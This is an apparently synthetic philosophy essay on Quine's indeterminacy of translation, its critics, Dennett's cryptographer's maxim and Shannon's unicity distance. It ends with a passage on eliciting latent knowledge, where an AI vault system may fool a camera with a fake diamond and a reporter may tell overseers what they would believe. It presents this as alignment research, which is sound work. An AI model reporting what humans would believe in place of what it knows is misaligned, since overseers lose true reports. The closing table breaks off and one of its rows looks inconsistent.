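# Quine's indeterminacy of translation and the problem of interpreting AI representations

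## Quine's argument that translation is indeterminate, 1960 to 1970

The American philosopher W. V. Quine put forward the indeterminacy of translation, a thesis in the philosophy of language, in *Word and Object* (1960). A translation manual, in his sense, pairs every sentence of one language with a sentence of another. Quine held that two manuals for the same language could both fit everything its speakers are disposed to say and still give conflicting translations. His claim was that no fact makes either manual the right one, not that the right one would be hard to find.

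A linguist who listens to a speaker of an unknown language has to work out what the speaker's words stand for. A researcher who studies an artificial neural network has a similar job. A neural network is a computer program made of many simple arithmetic units, joined by connections whose strengths training adjusts until the program does its task well. Nobody sets those strengths by hand, so nobody knows in advance what the parts do. The network's activations are the numbers it computes internally while it processes an input. A representation is a pattern in these activations that researchers take to stand for something, such as a rabbit in a photograph. The researcher wants to translate the pattern into English but has no dictionary. However, the researcher can see everything inside the network, while Quine's linguist sees only a speaker's behaviour and surroundings. How much this helps depends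 on what kind of problem Quine found.

### From "gavagai" to stimulus meaning

In Quine's thought experiment, radical translation, a linguist translates an unknown language from speakers' behaviour and surroundings alone, with no dictionary, interpreter or related language. He granted that nobody does this in its pure form, since linguists can usually find a chain of part-time interpreters.

A rabbit runs past, a native speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. To test the guess, the linguist has to ask "Gavagai?" in various situations and note whether the speaker assents, dissents or does neither. Waiting for more remarks is a poor test because the speaker volunteers only one sentence at a time. If the language has short sentences that mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit", a linguist who only listens never learns that "Animal" would also have been acceptable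 when the speaker said "Rabbit".

The linguist has to guess even which words mean "yes" and "no". If the speaker's answers are "Evet" and "Yok", the linguist can repeat the speaker's own remarks back and see which word usually follows. That word is probably "yes". If the later translations go badly, the linguist can drop the guess and try again.

Assent alone does not show that the current stimulation prompted it. A speaker who believes that a friend is away tracking a giraffe will assent all day to a sentence saying so, whatever is in view. Quine wanted only the stimulations that prompt an answer, so he defined them by a change of verdict. A stimulation belongs to the affirmative stimulus meaning of a sentence if the speaker would dissent from the sentence after some other stimulation and then assent to it after this one. The negative stimulus meaning is defined the same way, with assent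 and dissent swapped, and the sentence's stimulus meaning is the pair. Quine took the stimulations to be patterns of light at the eye, and their equivalents for the other senses, rather than rabbits, because a good fake rabbit would prompt the same answer.

Stimulus meaning also depends on what the speaker already knows. Quine imagined a local fly that hovers near rabbits. Natives who see the fly beside a blur in the grass will assent to "Gavagai?", but a linguist who has never heard of the fly would not assent to "Rabbit?". Quine saw no principled way to separate knowledge that a whole community shares from the meaning of its words. He could still grade sentences by how closely their stimulus meanings agree from speaker to speaker. Agreement is very high for "Red", fairly high for "Rabbit", and low for "Bachelor", since people with different acquaintances will assent to "Bachelor" when they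 see different faces. Sentences near the top of this scale are observation sentences. The linguist can translate them by ordinary induction, and although a translation may be wrong, there is a fact about whether it is correct.

### Why pointing does not help

All of this concerns "Gavagai" as a whole sentence and leaves open what the word "gavagai" refers to. The word might apply to rabbits, to undetached parts of rabbits, or to rabbit stages (brief slices of a rabbit's life). Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are its parts and its present stage, so the same stimulations prompt assent on every reading. Pointing can't distinguish the readings either, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of it.

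The obvious next step is to ask. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes a linguist who points to a rabbit's ear and then to its foot and asks whether this gavagai is the same as that one. The speaker says yes. An ear and a foot are different parts, so "gavagai" seems to mean the whole rabbit. But the question used a native expression that the linguist had already decided to translate as "is the same as". Someone who translates it as "is part of the same rabbit as" will hear the same yes and conclude that gavagais are parts. Quine made this move for stages, and the same adjustment works for "one" and for the plural:

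| Native expression | Rabbit manual | Part manual | Stage manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| "gavagai" | rabbit | undetached rabbit part | rabbit stage |
| the phrase for "same" | is the same as | is part of the same animal as | is a stage of the same animal as |
| "one gavagai" | one rabbit | parts of one rabbit | stages of one rabbit |
| the plural | more than one rabbit | parts of more than one rabbit | stages of more than one rabbit |

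Each column can be made to fit every answer the speaker gives, because a test of one word assumes a translation of the others, and the linguist can always adjust those translations.

Quine called these choices analytical hypotheses. The linguist cuts the stream of speech into recurring pieces, treats the pieces as words, and equates them with English words and constructions. The hypotheses should agree with the translations already made of observation sentences and of the native words for "and" and "not". They should translate sentences that natives accept under any stimulation into sentences that English speakers accept under any stimulation. If two native sentences have the same stimulus meaning for one speaker, their translations should also have the same stimulus meaning for an English speaker. Beyond those checks, the linguist projects English habits onto the speaker. Quine expected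 a working linguist to choose "rabbit", on the ground that conspicuous wholes tend to have short names. He thought this was a sensible practical rule but denied that it was a law about speech.

Quine gave no example of two complete rival manuals. He explained that each known language already has one established manual, and that making a second from scratch would mean repeating the whole enterprise. The explanation is fair, but it leaves the 1960 argument resting on how few checks there seem to be compared with the number of choices. Dolan (1967), writing in a machine-translation journal, objected that a theory can go beyond a fragment of the relevant evidence without going beyond all of it. Daniel Dennett later raised a related doubt, comparing rival manuals to a crossword with two complete solutions, which is possible in principle but hardly ever found.

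### Proxy functions

There is a stronger argument for the indeterminacy of reference, which does not require anyone to invent a clever translation manual. It uses a proxy function, a one-to-one reassignment of objects to words that leaves every sentence's truth value unchanged. Quine took up the argument in "Ontological Relativity" (1968), where he concluded that reference "proves behaviorally inscrutable" (quoted in Stephen Stich's *Dissonant Notes on the Theory of Reference*). He refined it over the following decades.

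In a world of three objects, a, b and c, we can map a to b, b to c, and c to a. A name that stood for a now stands for b, and a predicate that applied to a now applies to b. Names and predicates for b and c change in the same way.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| "Ann" names | a | b |
| "Ben" names | b | c |
| "white" is true of | a alone | b alone |
| "taller than" holds between | a and b | b and c |
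| "Ann is white" | true | true |
| "Ben is white" | false | false |
| "Ann is taller than Ben" | true | true |

The result holds for any one-to-one shift f that reaches every object. After the shift, "Ann" refers to f(Ann), and "white" applies to the objects f(x) for which x is white. Because f is one-to-one, "white" now applies to f(Ann) exactly when Ann is white, so "Ann is white" keeps its truth value. Because f also reaches every object, sentences with "something", "everything" or "exactly one" keep their truth values too.

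Ann's arrival in the room would not reveal the reinterpretation, because "is here" has shifted along with the other terms and is now true of b just when a is here. So a's arrival still prompts "Ann is here", and the sentence is still true.

In an example from Peter Hylton's entry on Quine in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we reinterpret every word for a physical object as referring to all of space and time except the region the object fills, and adjust the predicates to match. Asking a speaker whether she means the family dog or everything but the dog doesn't settle the question, because her answer can be reinterpreted in the same way. Quine thought such considerations amounted to a "trivial proof" that reference is indeterminate.

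The mathematics is not in dispute, but it proves only that the truth values of sentences do not fix reference. Someone can accept the proof and still reject Quine's conclusion if they believe that a natural relation, perhaps a causal one, ties "Ann" to *a*. George (2014), in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, locates the disagreement here. On his reading, Quine never took reference to be a hidden relation between words and things. When we say that another person's word refers to rabbits, we are only pairing it with our word "rabbit" in a translation manual that works. If several manuals work, there is no further question about what the word refers to. In our own language, it is trivial that "rabbit" refers to rabbits. Anyone who thinks reference is more than a pairing of words will want a further argument for Quine's conclusion.

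### Two arguments, from below and from above

In *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation* (1970), Quine complained that readers of *Word and Object* had taken the rabbit example to be the whole case and tried to dispose of it with ingenious tests. He now said the example had shown only the inscrutability of reference, which is indeterminacy about which objects a word refers to, even when the truth of every sentence is settled. "Gavagai" as a sentence has a perfectly good translation. Arguments from the reference of words press the thesis "from below". His main argument, "from above", concluded that whole sentences, some true and some false, could be equally good translations of one foreign sentence.

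Quine supposes that two physical theories, A and B, contradict each other yet agree with every possible observation, including those nobody makes. A linguist translating a foreign physicist can match the physicist's observation sentences with English ones, but must then translate the theoretical sentences. Because A and B have the same observational consequences, a linguist who holds A can still translate the physicist as believing either theory. Simplicity might decide between the translations if one needs far more roundabout rules. If both are about equally awkward, at different points, nothing else will decide, because new experiments cannot separate A from B and the physicist's answers to questions about theory also need translating. How much indeterminacy follows depends on how far one thinks observation leaves physical theory undetermined. Quine thought it left even ordinary talk about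 ordinary bodies undetermined.

This argument has become less convincing over time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Robert Kirk's objection that it works only if matching observation sentences exhausts the facts about translation, and that anyone who accepts this has already accepted indeterminacy, without any appeal to physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a translation must also preserve links between sentences, such as the way accepting one makes a speaker readier to accept another, and it is far from clear that two conflicting manuals could preserve all of these links. *On How to Avoid the Indeterminacy of Translation* (Raatikainen 2005) quotes Quine himself as saying in 1979 that he no longer liked the argument where one of the two theories is our own, because a sensible translator would then attribute our theory to the foreigner. He later called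 the indeterminacy of whole sentences a "conjecture".

Gilbert Harman gave a compact example of indeterminacy. Mathematicians can define numbers as sets in more than one way. John von Neumann defined each number as the set of all smaller numbers, so 3 is a member of 5. Ernst Zermelo defined each number as the set containing only the number just before it, so 3 is not a member of 5. Both definitions serve arithmetic equally well. But Harman and Quine both recognised that "3 is a member of 5" made no sense before anyone defined numbers as sets, so the example does not show an ordinary sentence with two opposite translations.

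### Chomsky's objection and the whole truth about nature

The linguist Noam Chomsky had meanwhile raised the most natural objection. He argued that every theory goes beyond its data, in physics as in linguistics, and asked, "But why should all of this occasion any surprise or concern?" Physicists do not conclude that there are no facts about electrons, so in his view linguists had no reason to conclude that there are no facts about meaning.

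A question is underdetermined when the available evidence fits several answers, though one of them may be the true one. It is indeterminate when several answers fit all the facts there are, so nothing makes one of them the true one. Chomsky granted that translation is underdetermined but saw no reason to call it indeterminate as well. Quine answered in *Replies* (1968) that translation is underdetermined just as physics is, but that its indeterminacy is "parallel but additional". He said that even if we accepted current physics and added every other truth about nature, observable or not, past or future, this "whole truth about nature" would leave the choice between translation manuals open. Physics has no such additional indeterminacy, since there is no higher standpoint from which to judge our best physical theory. Once we adopt that theory, the facts about electrons are fixed, but there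 is still no fact about which manual is correct.

This reply states Quine's position far more clearly than the book did, but its argument is thin. It shows that translation would be worse off than physics if no physical fact, however deep, bears on which manual is right, but it gives no reason to believe that none does.

The reason matters to anyone who can look inside the system under study. If Chomsky is right, a speaker's brain holds further evidence, and so do a network's activations. Researchers might then be able to choose between two readings that fit all of a network's outputs by looking at how it produces them. If Quine is right, even a complete record of the activations could fail to favor either reading. This is a practical issue for work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training an AI system to report what it believes, including what its trainers cannot check.

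Quine considered whether examining a speaker's brain could settle how to translate their words. In 1960 he excluded neural details from his definition of stimulus meaning because he was after shared usage and wanted to "keep clear of" the speaker's "idiosyncratic neural routings". To those who expected a bilingual's nerves to settle the matter, he replied that the nerves might well contain a private translation manual, but another bilingual could have a conflicting one and speak both languages in just the same way. In 1970 he went further and wrote that the problem "is not one of hidden facts" such as brain physiology might uncover. He held that a real difference between mental states should have a physical mechanism behind it, but a difference that we can merely phrase in words need not.

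These remarks do not apply equally well to neural networks. The 1960 reason depends on language being social, but a researcher who asks what a particular network has learned wants to know about the very routings that Quine set aside. The 1970 claim would apply, but Quine asserted it without examining any mechanism. Proxy functions pose a harder problem because shifting the reference of every word changes nothing physical, inside the head or outside it. No inspection could therefore reveal which reference is correct unless some physical relation already counts as reference.

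### Behaviourism and the missing formulation

Many philosophers have dismissed the thesis as a leftover of behaviourism, the programme in psychology that tried to do without inner states. Raatikainen quotes Quine as accepting that the thesis follows from his behaviourism and adding that in linguistics "the behaviorist approach is mandatory". But Quine's behaviourism was mild. He welcomed innate mechanisms for learning language, and told Harman in *Replies* that beliefs should have the status of hypothetical states of the nervous system. He also counted blushing, stammering and running away as evidence, along with assent and dissent. As Raatikainen reconstructs his view, Quine insisted that people learn language by observing one another, without telepathy, and that meaning therefore cannot go beyond what observable behaviour in observable circumstances can teach.

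The collapse of behaviourism in psychology does not refute that premise, but the premise is still open to question. People who learn from public evidence may end up with inner states that the evidence did not determine, and a critic may hold that those states are part of what they mean. The premise also concerns a public language. A network's activations are not words that anyone taught it by example, so the argument from language learning has little direct bearing on them.

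George sees a weakness earlier in Quine's argument, in the notion of assent. Assent supplies the linguist's data, so observers must be able to see it. It therefore cannot be inner agreement. Quine suggests that it consists in activated muscle fibres, but observers usually cannot see those either. On George's view, Quine never successfully explained what his linguist was recording.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, later known for his work on the risks of AI, made a broader complaint in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* (1995). He wrote that nobody had given a satisfactory formulation of the thesis, or a good argument for or against it. If the thesis concerns translation in the everyday sense, then tone and style matter, and a translation manual could get these wrong while preserving the conditions under which each sentence is true. If the test of a manual is usefulness, he imagined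 a program that translates German perfectly except that it puts "It is not the case that" in front of every sentence. The program would make its inventor rich, since a secretary could strike out the extra words, but every translation it gave would contradict the original. If the test is fit with the evidence, Quine never specified exactly what counts as evidence.

Bostrom's remedy was to treat the thesis as a question about whether rival manuals that fit all the facts assign radically different truth conditions to the same sentence. He argued that indeterminacy, understood this way, comes in degrees, and he expected the degree to be "probably not very high".

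## Dennett's crossword puzzle and other appeals to constraints, 1974 to 2018

If indeterminacy comes in degrees, as Bostrom suggested, then asking more of a translation should reduce it. The American philosopher David Lewis made a systematic attempt at this in "Radical Interpretation" (1974). As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, his interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to say what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis was not asking how anyone could find this out. Like Quine, he wanted to know whether the physical facts settle it at all. He set six conditions on a good answer:

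- Charity: Karl should mostly believe and desire what someone in his circumstances ought to, which leaves room for mistakes.
- Rationalization: his beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does.
- Truthfulness: he should be willing to assert only what he thinks very probably true.
- Generativity: a finite set of simple, uniform rules should yield the meanings of his sentences.
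- Manifestation: his beliefs should normally show in how he is disposed to speak and act.
- Triangle: what he means should come out the same whether the interpreter writes in English or in Italian.

Lewis doubted that two interpretations could meet all six conditions perfectly and still attribute radically different beliefs to Karl. If someone produced such a pair, he would conclude that philosophers had not yet found all the conditions. This makes his position hard to refute, but it also weakens it as an argument against Quine, because answering every counterexample with a new condition assumes that there is one right interpretation.

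David Lewis was less troubled by indeterminacy in Quine's rabbit example. In 1975 he wrote that we should distrust any method that claims to settle whether a tribe's word "gavagai" is true of rabbits or of their time-slices, since "you can give their language a good grammar of either kind."

### White rabbits

The Oxford philosopher Gareth Evans thought a method did exist. In "Identity and Predication" (1975) he looked at how words combine. Suppose the natives have a word for "white" and can say "white gavagai". The linguist shows them a brown rabbit with one white foot. A white rabbit part is in view, so if "gavagai" meant "rabbit part", they should assent to "White gavagai?". But they dissent, and assent only when most of a single rabbit is white. The obvious explanation is that "gavagai" applies to whole rabbits.

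Quine could answer much as he did about the native phrase for "same". The linguist can translate the combination as "part of a white rabbit". The foot of a brown rabbit is not part of a white rabbit, so the part manual now predicts the dissent too. This translation requires an awkward rule for adjectives. The rule can't just use "part of a white thing", because the foot is itself a white thing, so it has to supply the right whole for each noun. Evans wanted a theory that explains how speakers understand new combinations of words, and for that purpose the awkwardness counts against the part manual. For Quine it was only a practical reason to prefer the rabbit manual. The objection does not apply to proxy functions, which reinterpret "white" along with "gavagai" from the start.

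Werning's later attempt to derive determinate meanings from the way words combine has a similar limit. *Compositionality, Context, Categories and the Indeterminacy of Translation* accepts Quine's account of the meanings of observation sentences and uses a theorem by the logician Wilfrid Hodges to extend those meanings to the expressions inside the sentences. The extension is unique only "up to isomorphism", which leaves room for one-to-one substitutions that preserve the structure, such as those made by proxy functions. Kupffer replied that the theorem does not solve Quine's problem and that Werning's methods support the indeterminacy thesis.

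### Putnam's objection to every constraint

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in papers of 1977 and 1980 that no added constraint could fix reference. His model-theoretic argument starts from a theory that is ideal by every standard we have, including consistency, completeness and fit with all the evidence. Logicians have proved that every consistent theory has a model, which is a collection of objects together with an assignment of the theory's words to those objects that makes all its sentences true. If the world contains as many objects as the model, we can pair each object in the model with a different object in the world, and let each word stand for the partners of the objects it stood for in the model. All the theory's sentences are then true of the world, whatever else the world is like.

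Putnam's argument goes further than proxy functions, which only show that we can shift reference while keeping the truths we already have. He was arguing against realists who believe that even an ideal theory could be false. They have to explain why the assignment of reference that makes the theory true is not the intended one.

Putnam wrote that "We interpret our languages, or nothing does," and he denied that causation could pick out the intended assignment for us. A realist might say that "rabbit" refers to rabbits because rabbits cause us to use the word. Putnam answered that this claim is just one more piece of theory. We can reassign the word "cause" as easily as "rabbit", so the claim stays true while "rabbit" refers to something else. The same will happen to any other constraint we add.

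Lewis had to take Putnam's argument seriously because he held that our words refer to whatever makes our overall theory come out true, and Putnam had shown that far too many assignments do so. He replied, in papers of 1983 and 1984, that a constraint on reference need not depend on how we interpret our statement of it. If causation helps to fix reference, the causal relations themselves do so, however we interpret the word "cause". Lewis then added his own constraint, that a word refers to the most natural of the candidates that fit our use of it.

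His example was "grue", a colour word invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. "Grue" applies to green things up to some future time t and to blue things after t. Every emerald that anyone has called green so far was also grue, so past use does not show whether "green" means green or grue. Lewis held that "green" means green because green things are all of a kind in a way that grue things are not, and that this is a fact about the world rather than about our language.

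The reply stops Putnam's regress, but only for someone who accepts as a basic, unexplained fact that some classes of things are natural. It is also more convincing for some words than for others. Most people will agree that grue is a contrived property, but it is much less clear that a rabbit is a more natural thing than a stage of a rabbit. In 1975 Lewis had distrusted attempts to decide between those two.

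### The crossword and the cryptographer

Daniel Dennett took Quine's course on the philosophy of language at Harvard in 1960, when *Word and Object* had just come out, and later defended the indeterminacy thesis. But he also thought that indeterminacy hardly ever matters in practice, for a reason that did not depend on natural properties.

Dennett held that having beliefs consists in behaving in ways that others can predict by taking what he called the intentional stance. We treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. We can predict what a pot on a stove will do from physics, and what an alarm clock will do from its design, but the intentional stance works far better for a person or a good chess computer. Since an interpretation only has to predict behaviour, two different interpretations could in principle predict it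 equally well.

In a 2020 exchange of letters with the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, Dennett described a crossword puzzle with two different solutions and no fact that makes either one correct. The composer had to work hard to make it. Dennett then asked how much harder it would be to take everything people have ever said, in all languages, and produce "a pair of equally good versions of Google Translate that disagreed".

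Dennett's general rule, which he called the cryptographer's maxim, is that whoever finds one solution to a rich enough puzzle has almost certainly found the only one. He had made the same comparison by 2007, without the crossword, when he said that a cryptographer who finds a decoding that makes sense can stop looking. *Intuition Pumps quotes by Daniel Dennett* (2013), a blogger's selection from his book *Intuition Pumps*, includes a longer version. There Dennett calls a single solution "the immensely probable result of very powerful constraints", not a metaphysical necessity. He argues that people are under far more constraints than crosswords, because their brains belong to bodies with a personal and an evolutionary history. He therefore judged the indeterminacy of radical translation "truly negligible in practice".

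Dennett still did not believe in real meanings hidden in the head. If two interpretations did survive every test, he wrote, there would be no deeper facts to show which was right. When two interpretations threaten to tie, more facts about how the person behaves or would behave, which he called "shallow" facts, break the tie. Quine concluded more harshly that where people's speech dispositions leave a question about meaning open, "so much the worse for the terminology of meaning", in a passage that *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) reproduces. Dennett was content to keep talking about meaning because he thought the best interpretation under all the everyday constraints was objective enough.

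A real puzzle supports Dennett's point that a rival solution is hard to build. The blog post *Fully Schrödinger crosswords* takes up a challenge from Kory Mathewson, who wanted a five-by-five crossword with no black squares and two solutions that share no word, where every clue fits both answers. Mathewson had never seen a person make one. The blogger used a computer program to fill grids with words, chose two of the grids, and then wrote ten clues, each of which had to fit a pair of unrelated words. "Trumpet" works for both BOAST and BLAST, and "Jump stylishly" for LUNGE and SEGUE, but the blogger never found a clue for HOWDY and TABLE. The finished puzzle works, but it relies on loose clues such as "Showy" and "White in color", and a slightly more exact clue would often rule out one of the answers. The task also gets harder as the grid grows, because each extra clue must happen to fit two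 more words.

### How much text a cipher needs

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had made the idea precise for ciphers in 1949. His unicity distance is the length of coded text at which we should expect only one sensible decoding to remain. A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another throughout the message. It has 26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1 possible keys, or about 2^88.4. Finding the right one takes about 88 bits of information, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities.

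English supplies this information because it is redundant. A random letter carries about 4.7 bits. A letter in English text carries only about 1.5 bits, since a reader can often guess what comes next. The difference, 3.2 bits, is how much each letter of the message helps to rule out wrong keys. A wrong key turns the message into more or less random letters, and the chance that n random letters will read as English is about 2^(−3.2n). The expected number of wrong keys that still give plausible text is therefore

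2^(88.4 − 3.2n)

which falls to 1 when n is 88.4 ÷ 3.2, or about 28 letters.

| Letters of coded text | Wrong keys expected to give plausible text |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 100 million billion |
| 20 | about 22 million |
| 24 | about 3,000 |
| 28 | fewer than one |
| 40 | about one in a trillion |

These are rough averages. For instance, two keys that differ only in letters the message never uses give the same text, so they are not rivals. But adding eight letters to the message cuts the average number of wrong keys from 22 million to fewer than one.

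Nobody has measured the corresponding quantities for translation. A manual for a whole language involves far more choices than a 26-letter key, but a lifetime of speech also provides far more than 28 letters of evidence. A good argument for the maxim is that the linguist will end up with one manual as long as each new sentence rules out a fair share of the wrong ones that remain.

The comparison with ciphers also relies on assumptions that Quine's linguist can't make. The cryptographer knows in advance what sensible English looks like. The linguist has no such standard for the native's remarks and has to use their own sense of what is sensible, as Lewis's principle of charity recommends. The writer of a coded message also used a particular key, so if two keys fit the message, one of them would still be right, and the case would be one of underdetermination, not indeterminacy. Dennett's crossword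 is a better comparison on this point because its composer meant it to have both solutions.

### Rivals that more text cannot remove

The larger problem is that Shannon's estimate assumes a wrong key produces gibberish, so each new letter tests the key again. A rival key that fits the text by accident will soon fail, but someone can also build a rival by a rule that guarantees a fit.

A proxy function is such a rule. In an example from Donald Davidson, a student of Quine's, one interpreter takes "Rome" to refer to Rome. Another takes it to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and takes "is a city in Italy" to be true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. The same rule reinterprets every sentence, so the second interpreter doesn't need luck when the speaker mentions Rome again. If there are S rivals of this kind, the expected number of wrong readings in the cipher calculation becomes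 S + 2^(88.4 − 3.2n). With more text, this number approaches S rather than zero.

Crosswords can have systematic rival solutions too. Suppose the grid has no black squares and the clues come in two ordered lists, without numbers or the headings "across" and "down". Anyone who solves the puzzle can get a second solution by swapping the rows with the columns. A larger grid or more exact clues would not rule this out. Restoring the headings would settle which solution is correct, and Dennett could call that a shallow fact. However, a proxy function reinterprets every word in the language, including any we might use as a heading.

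Dennett knew about rivals of this sort. In 2007 he called it trivial to invent a code on which a text means anything you like, and he trusted the decoder to prefer an efficient solution. The Rome example illustrates this, since "100 miles south of Rome" is longer than "Rome". But which manual is shorter depends on the language we write it in. In a language whose basic colour words are "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" means blue up to t and green afterwards, "green" needs the long definition "grue up to t and bleen afterwards". Dennett would need something like Lewis's natural properties to claim that our language is the right one for measuring efficiency. Or he could say that the linguist's own language is good enough, since he was only claiming a practical result.

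In practice, a linguist with one detailed manual that works has little reason to fear that a colleague will find an unrelated manual that works just as well. Anyone who claims that ordinary sentences have two opposite translations should have to produce them, and Quine never did. But the maxim does not rule out rival manuals derived from the working one by a rule, and the argument for the inscrutability of reference uses rivals of this kind.

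Davidson thought that such rivals were harmless, like the Fahrenheit and centigrade scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. That seems right for "Rome", where the two interpreters agree about which sentences are true. But he also described a case where they disagree, in which a speaker calls emeralds "blue". We can say either that she means green by "blue" and is right about emeralds, or that she means blue and is wrong about them. Her sentence "That emerald is blue" is true on the first interpretation and false on the second, and Davidson held that nothing in the world decides between them. Dennett's shallow facts may help more than Davidson allowed, because if she also calls grass "blue" and the sky "green", she has probably swapped the words.

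### How common are ties?

Dennett was inconsistent about how often interpretations tie. In *Intuition Pumps* he called the worry about ties vanishingly small. In 2018, replying to the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki, he wrote that there can always be "a tie for first" between two ways of assigning meaning to an agent's behaviour. He added that one interpretation sometimes proves substantially better in the end, "but don't count on it".

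The philosopher Ruth Millikan had noticed the problem years before. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, she observed that Dennett "seems to vacillate". In a 1990 paper, he attributed to Quine the view that there *may* be no deeper facts to settle what a person believes, but in a footnote to the same sentence he wrote that he had argued at length that there *are* none. Millikan pointed out that Quine's thesis was that translation is always indeterminate, and that Quine's reasons, if they are good, support that thesis and not a weaker one.

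In her own view, what a mental state represents depends on what natural selection, or learning, designed it to represent. That can be unclear. When a frog's eye prompts its tongue to flick out, the signal might stand for a fly or for food, and perhaps nothing in the frog's evolutionary history determines which. But this unclarity does not spread to everything else in the frog's head, as it would if every meaning depended on every other. She also thinks a person's beliefs would not be indeterminate just because we have to guess at them all together.

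Her contrast between local and widespread unclarity suggests a way to make Dennett consistent. His claim in *Intuition Pumps* concerns two radically different interpretations of a whole person, and he conceded to Millikan that such pairs are extremely unlikely. Ties over a single belief may still be fairly common. The philosopher Saul Kripke imagined a Frenchman, Pierre, who hears in France that "Londres" is pretty, later moves to an ugly part of London, and never realises that London and "Londres" are the same city. Dennett saw no clear answer as to which beliefs about London belong on a list of Pierre's beliefs. Millikan said that Pierre has two thoughts of one city and is not confused beyond that.

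They also differ about what an interpreter could find inside the head. Dennett compared an interpretation of a brain structure to a programmer's comment on a few lines of code. A good comment is an illuminating label, but it does not translate a sentence of some inner language, which he jokingly called "Brainish". Millikan expected an interpreter to find more, because she thought that the inner parts of a mind mostly have quite definite jobs, including representing particular things, and that the history of their design determines those jobs.

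## Translating a machine's model of the world, 2011 to 2026

When a machine changes its model of the world, its programmers may have to translate the goal they gave it. For example, they might define the goal in terms of atoms, and the machine might later adopt quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed matching the states of the old and new models by their structure, so that each model could simulate the other. When an agent learned that its corridor had five places rather than four, the best match paired the ends correctly and split the new middle place about equally between the two old middle places.

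Ontology identification is the general problem of finding which parts of an AI system's model of the world correspond to given human concepts. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) credit de Blanc with the first account of it they know of. They treat it as a central difficulty of ELK, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it believes.

### The diamond in the vault

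In their example, an AI system runs a vault that holds a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't follow what the vault's many machines are doing. The system contains a predictor, a network that forecasts what the camera will show, given its view so far and a proposed sequence of actions. A search procedure tests many sequences with the predictor, and the system carries out the one whose forecast people should like best.

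The search might find a sequence of actions that leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal while a thief steals the diamond. The predicted picture would look perfect, but the predictor could hardly have forecast it correctly without representing, in some form, that the diamond would be gone.

To let the owner ask about this, the trainers add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer correctly where people would be fooled.

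To show how this can fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the humans both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables in which arrows show what depends on what, with probabilities attached. The human net might have one variable for the diamond's location, while the predictor's net has a variable for what is at each point in space. One possible reporter, the direct translator, searches those points for the diamond and sets the human variable to match. Another, the human simulator, takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

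| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | a diamond | yes | yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it | an empty pedestal | no | no |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | a diamond | no | yes |

The training cases all resemble the first two rows, so training cannot distinguish between the reporters. If the people labelling the cases sometimes make mistakes, training will even favour the human simulator, which reproduces their mistakes.

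This is underdetermination, not indeterminacy, because the diamond is either in the room or not, and one of the two reporters is wrong. Christiano and colleagues keep to questions that have a definite answer in this way. They set aside cases such as a thief replacing the diamond's atoms one by one over many years.

### Attempts to single out the translator

Christiano and colleagues treat their research as a game in which one player proposes a way to train the reporter and the other looks for a case where it fails. One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the right answers. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who checks only a few of the others will miss the trick, and so will a reporter that imitates such observers. But a reporter that imitates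 a more thorough observer, one who checks all hundred, would perform perfectly in training and still miss a trick based on physics that no human understands.

AI assistants could help people learn more physics, but training a network may remain a far more efficient way to discover it than any process people can follow. People could instead adopt whichever model forecasts best, but that model may have no variable for "diamond", in which case they could not tell from its excellent forecasts whether the diamond was safe.

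At this point the trainers are much like Quine's linguist, except that they can watch the whole model at work. Christiano and colleagues compare their position to receiving the code that runs our universe and the program that turns it into a video of us walking around. They suggest that our understanding might "click into place" once somebody found the true correspondence between the code and everyday things. This is very close to the cryptographer's maxim, but they don't rely on it. They want to describe how people would recognise the right correspondence for any model. They concede that they cannot say precisely what the translating functions should do, or even why such functions should exist.

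One of their ideas uses the reasoning behind the maxim. If the predictor describes the world in quarks, the trainers don't need to know which arrangements of quarks are diamonds. They can say that diamonds are rare and hard, that they sparkle, and that they occur in the earth's mantle, and then search the predictor for whatever fits. A few facts may be enough to find it, and the trainers can then check the result against everything else people know about diamonds. But "what a person would take to be a diamond" could pass the same checks. The trainers would have to set up the search to exclude this answer, and Christiano and colleagues were not sure that this was possible.

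Simplicity is a less reliable guide than Dennett's trust in efficient solutions suggests. For a large enough predictor, the human simulator could be simpler than the direct translator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only a dictionary, but that dictionary may grow with the predictor and the model of human reasoning does not.

The trainers can also compare a reporter's answers across many cases. Suppose a plan repeatedly accesses one location in the computer's memory. The predictor's model gives a 49% chance that this corrupts the camera, so that the diamond appears safe whatever happens to it, and a 1% chance that the vault stops the thief. People see nothing special in the memory access and think tampering and a successful defence equally unlikely. So when the camera shows a safe diamond, as it does about half the time, they consider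 the two explanations equally likely.

| Over many runs of such plans | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Reports tampering | 49% | 25% |
| Reports that the diamond is safe | 1% | 25% |
| Reports both | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Would report both if the two were unrelated | 0.5% | 6% |

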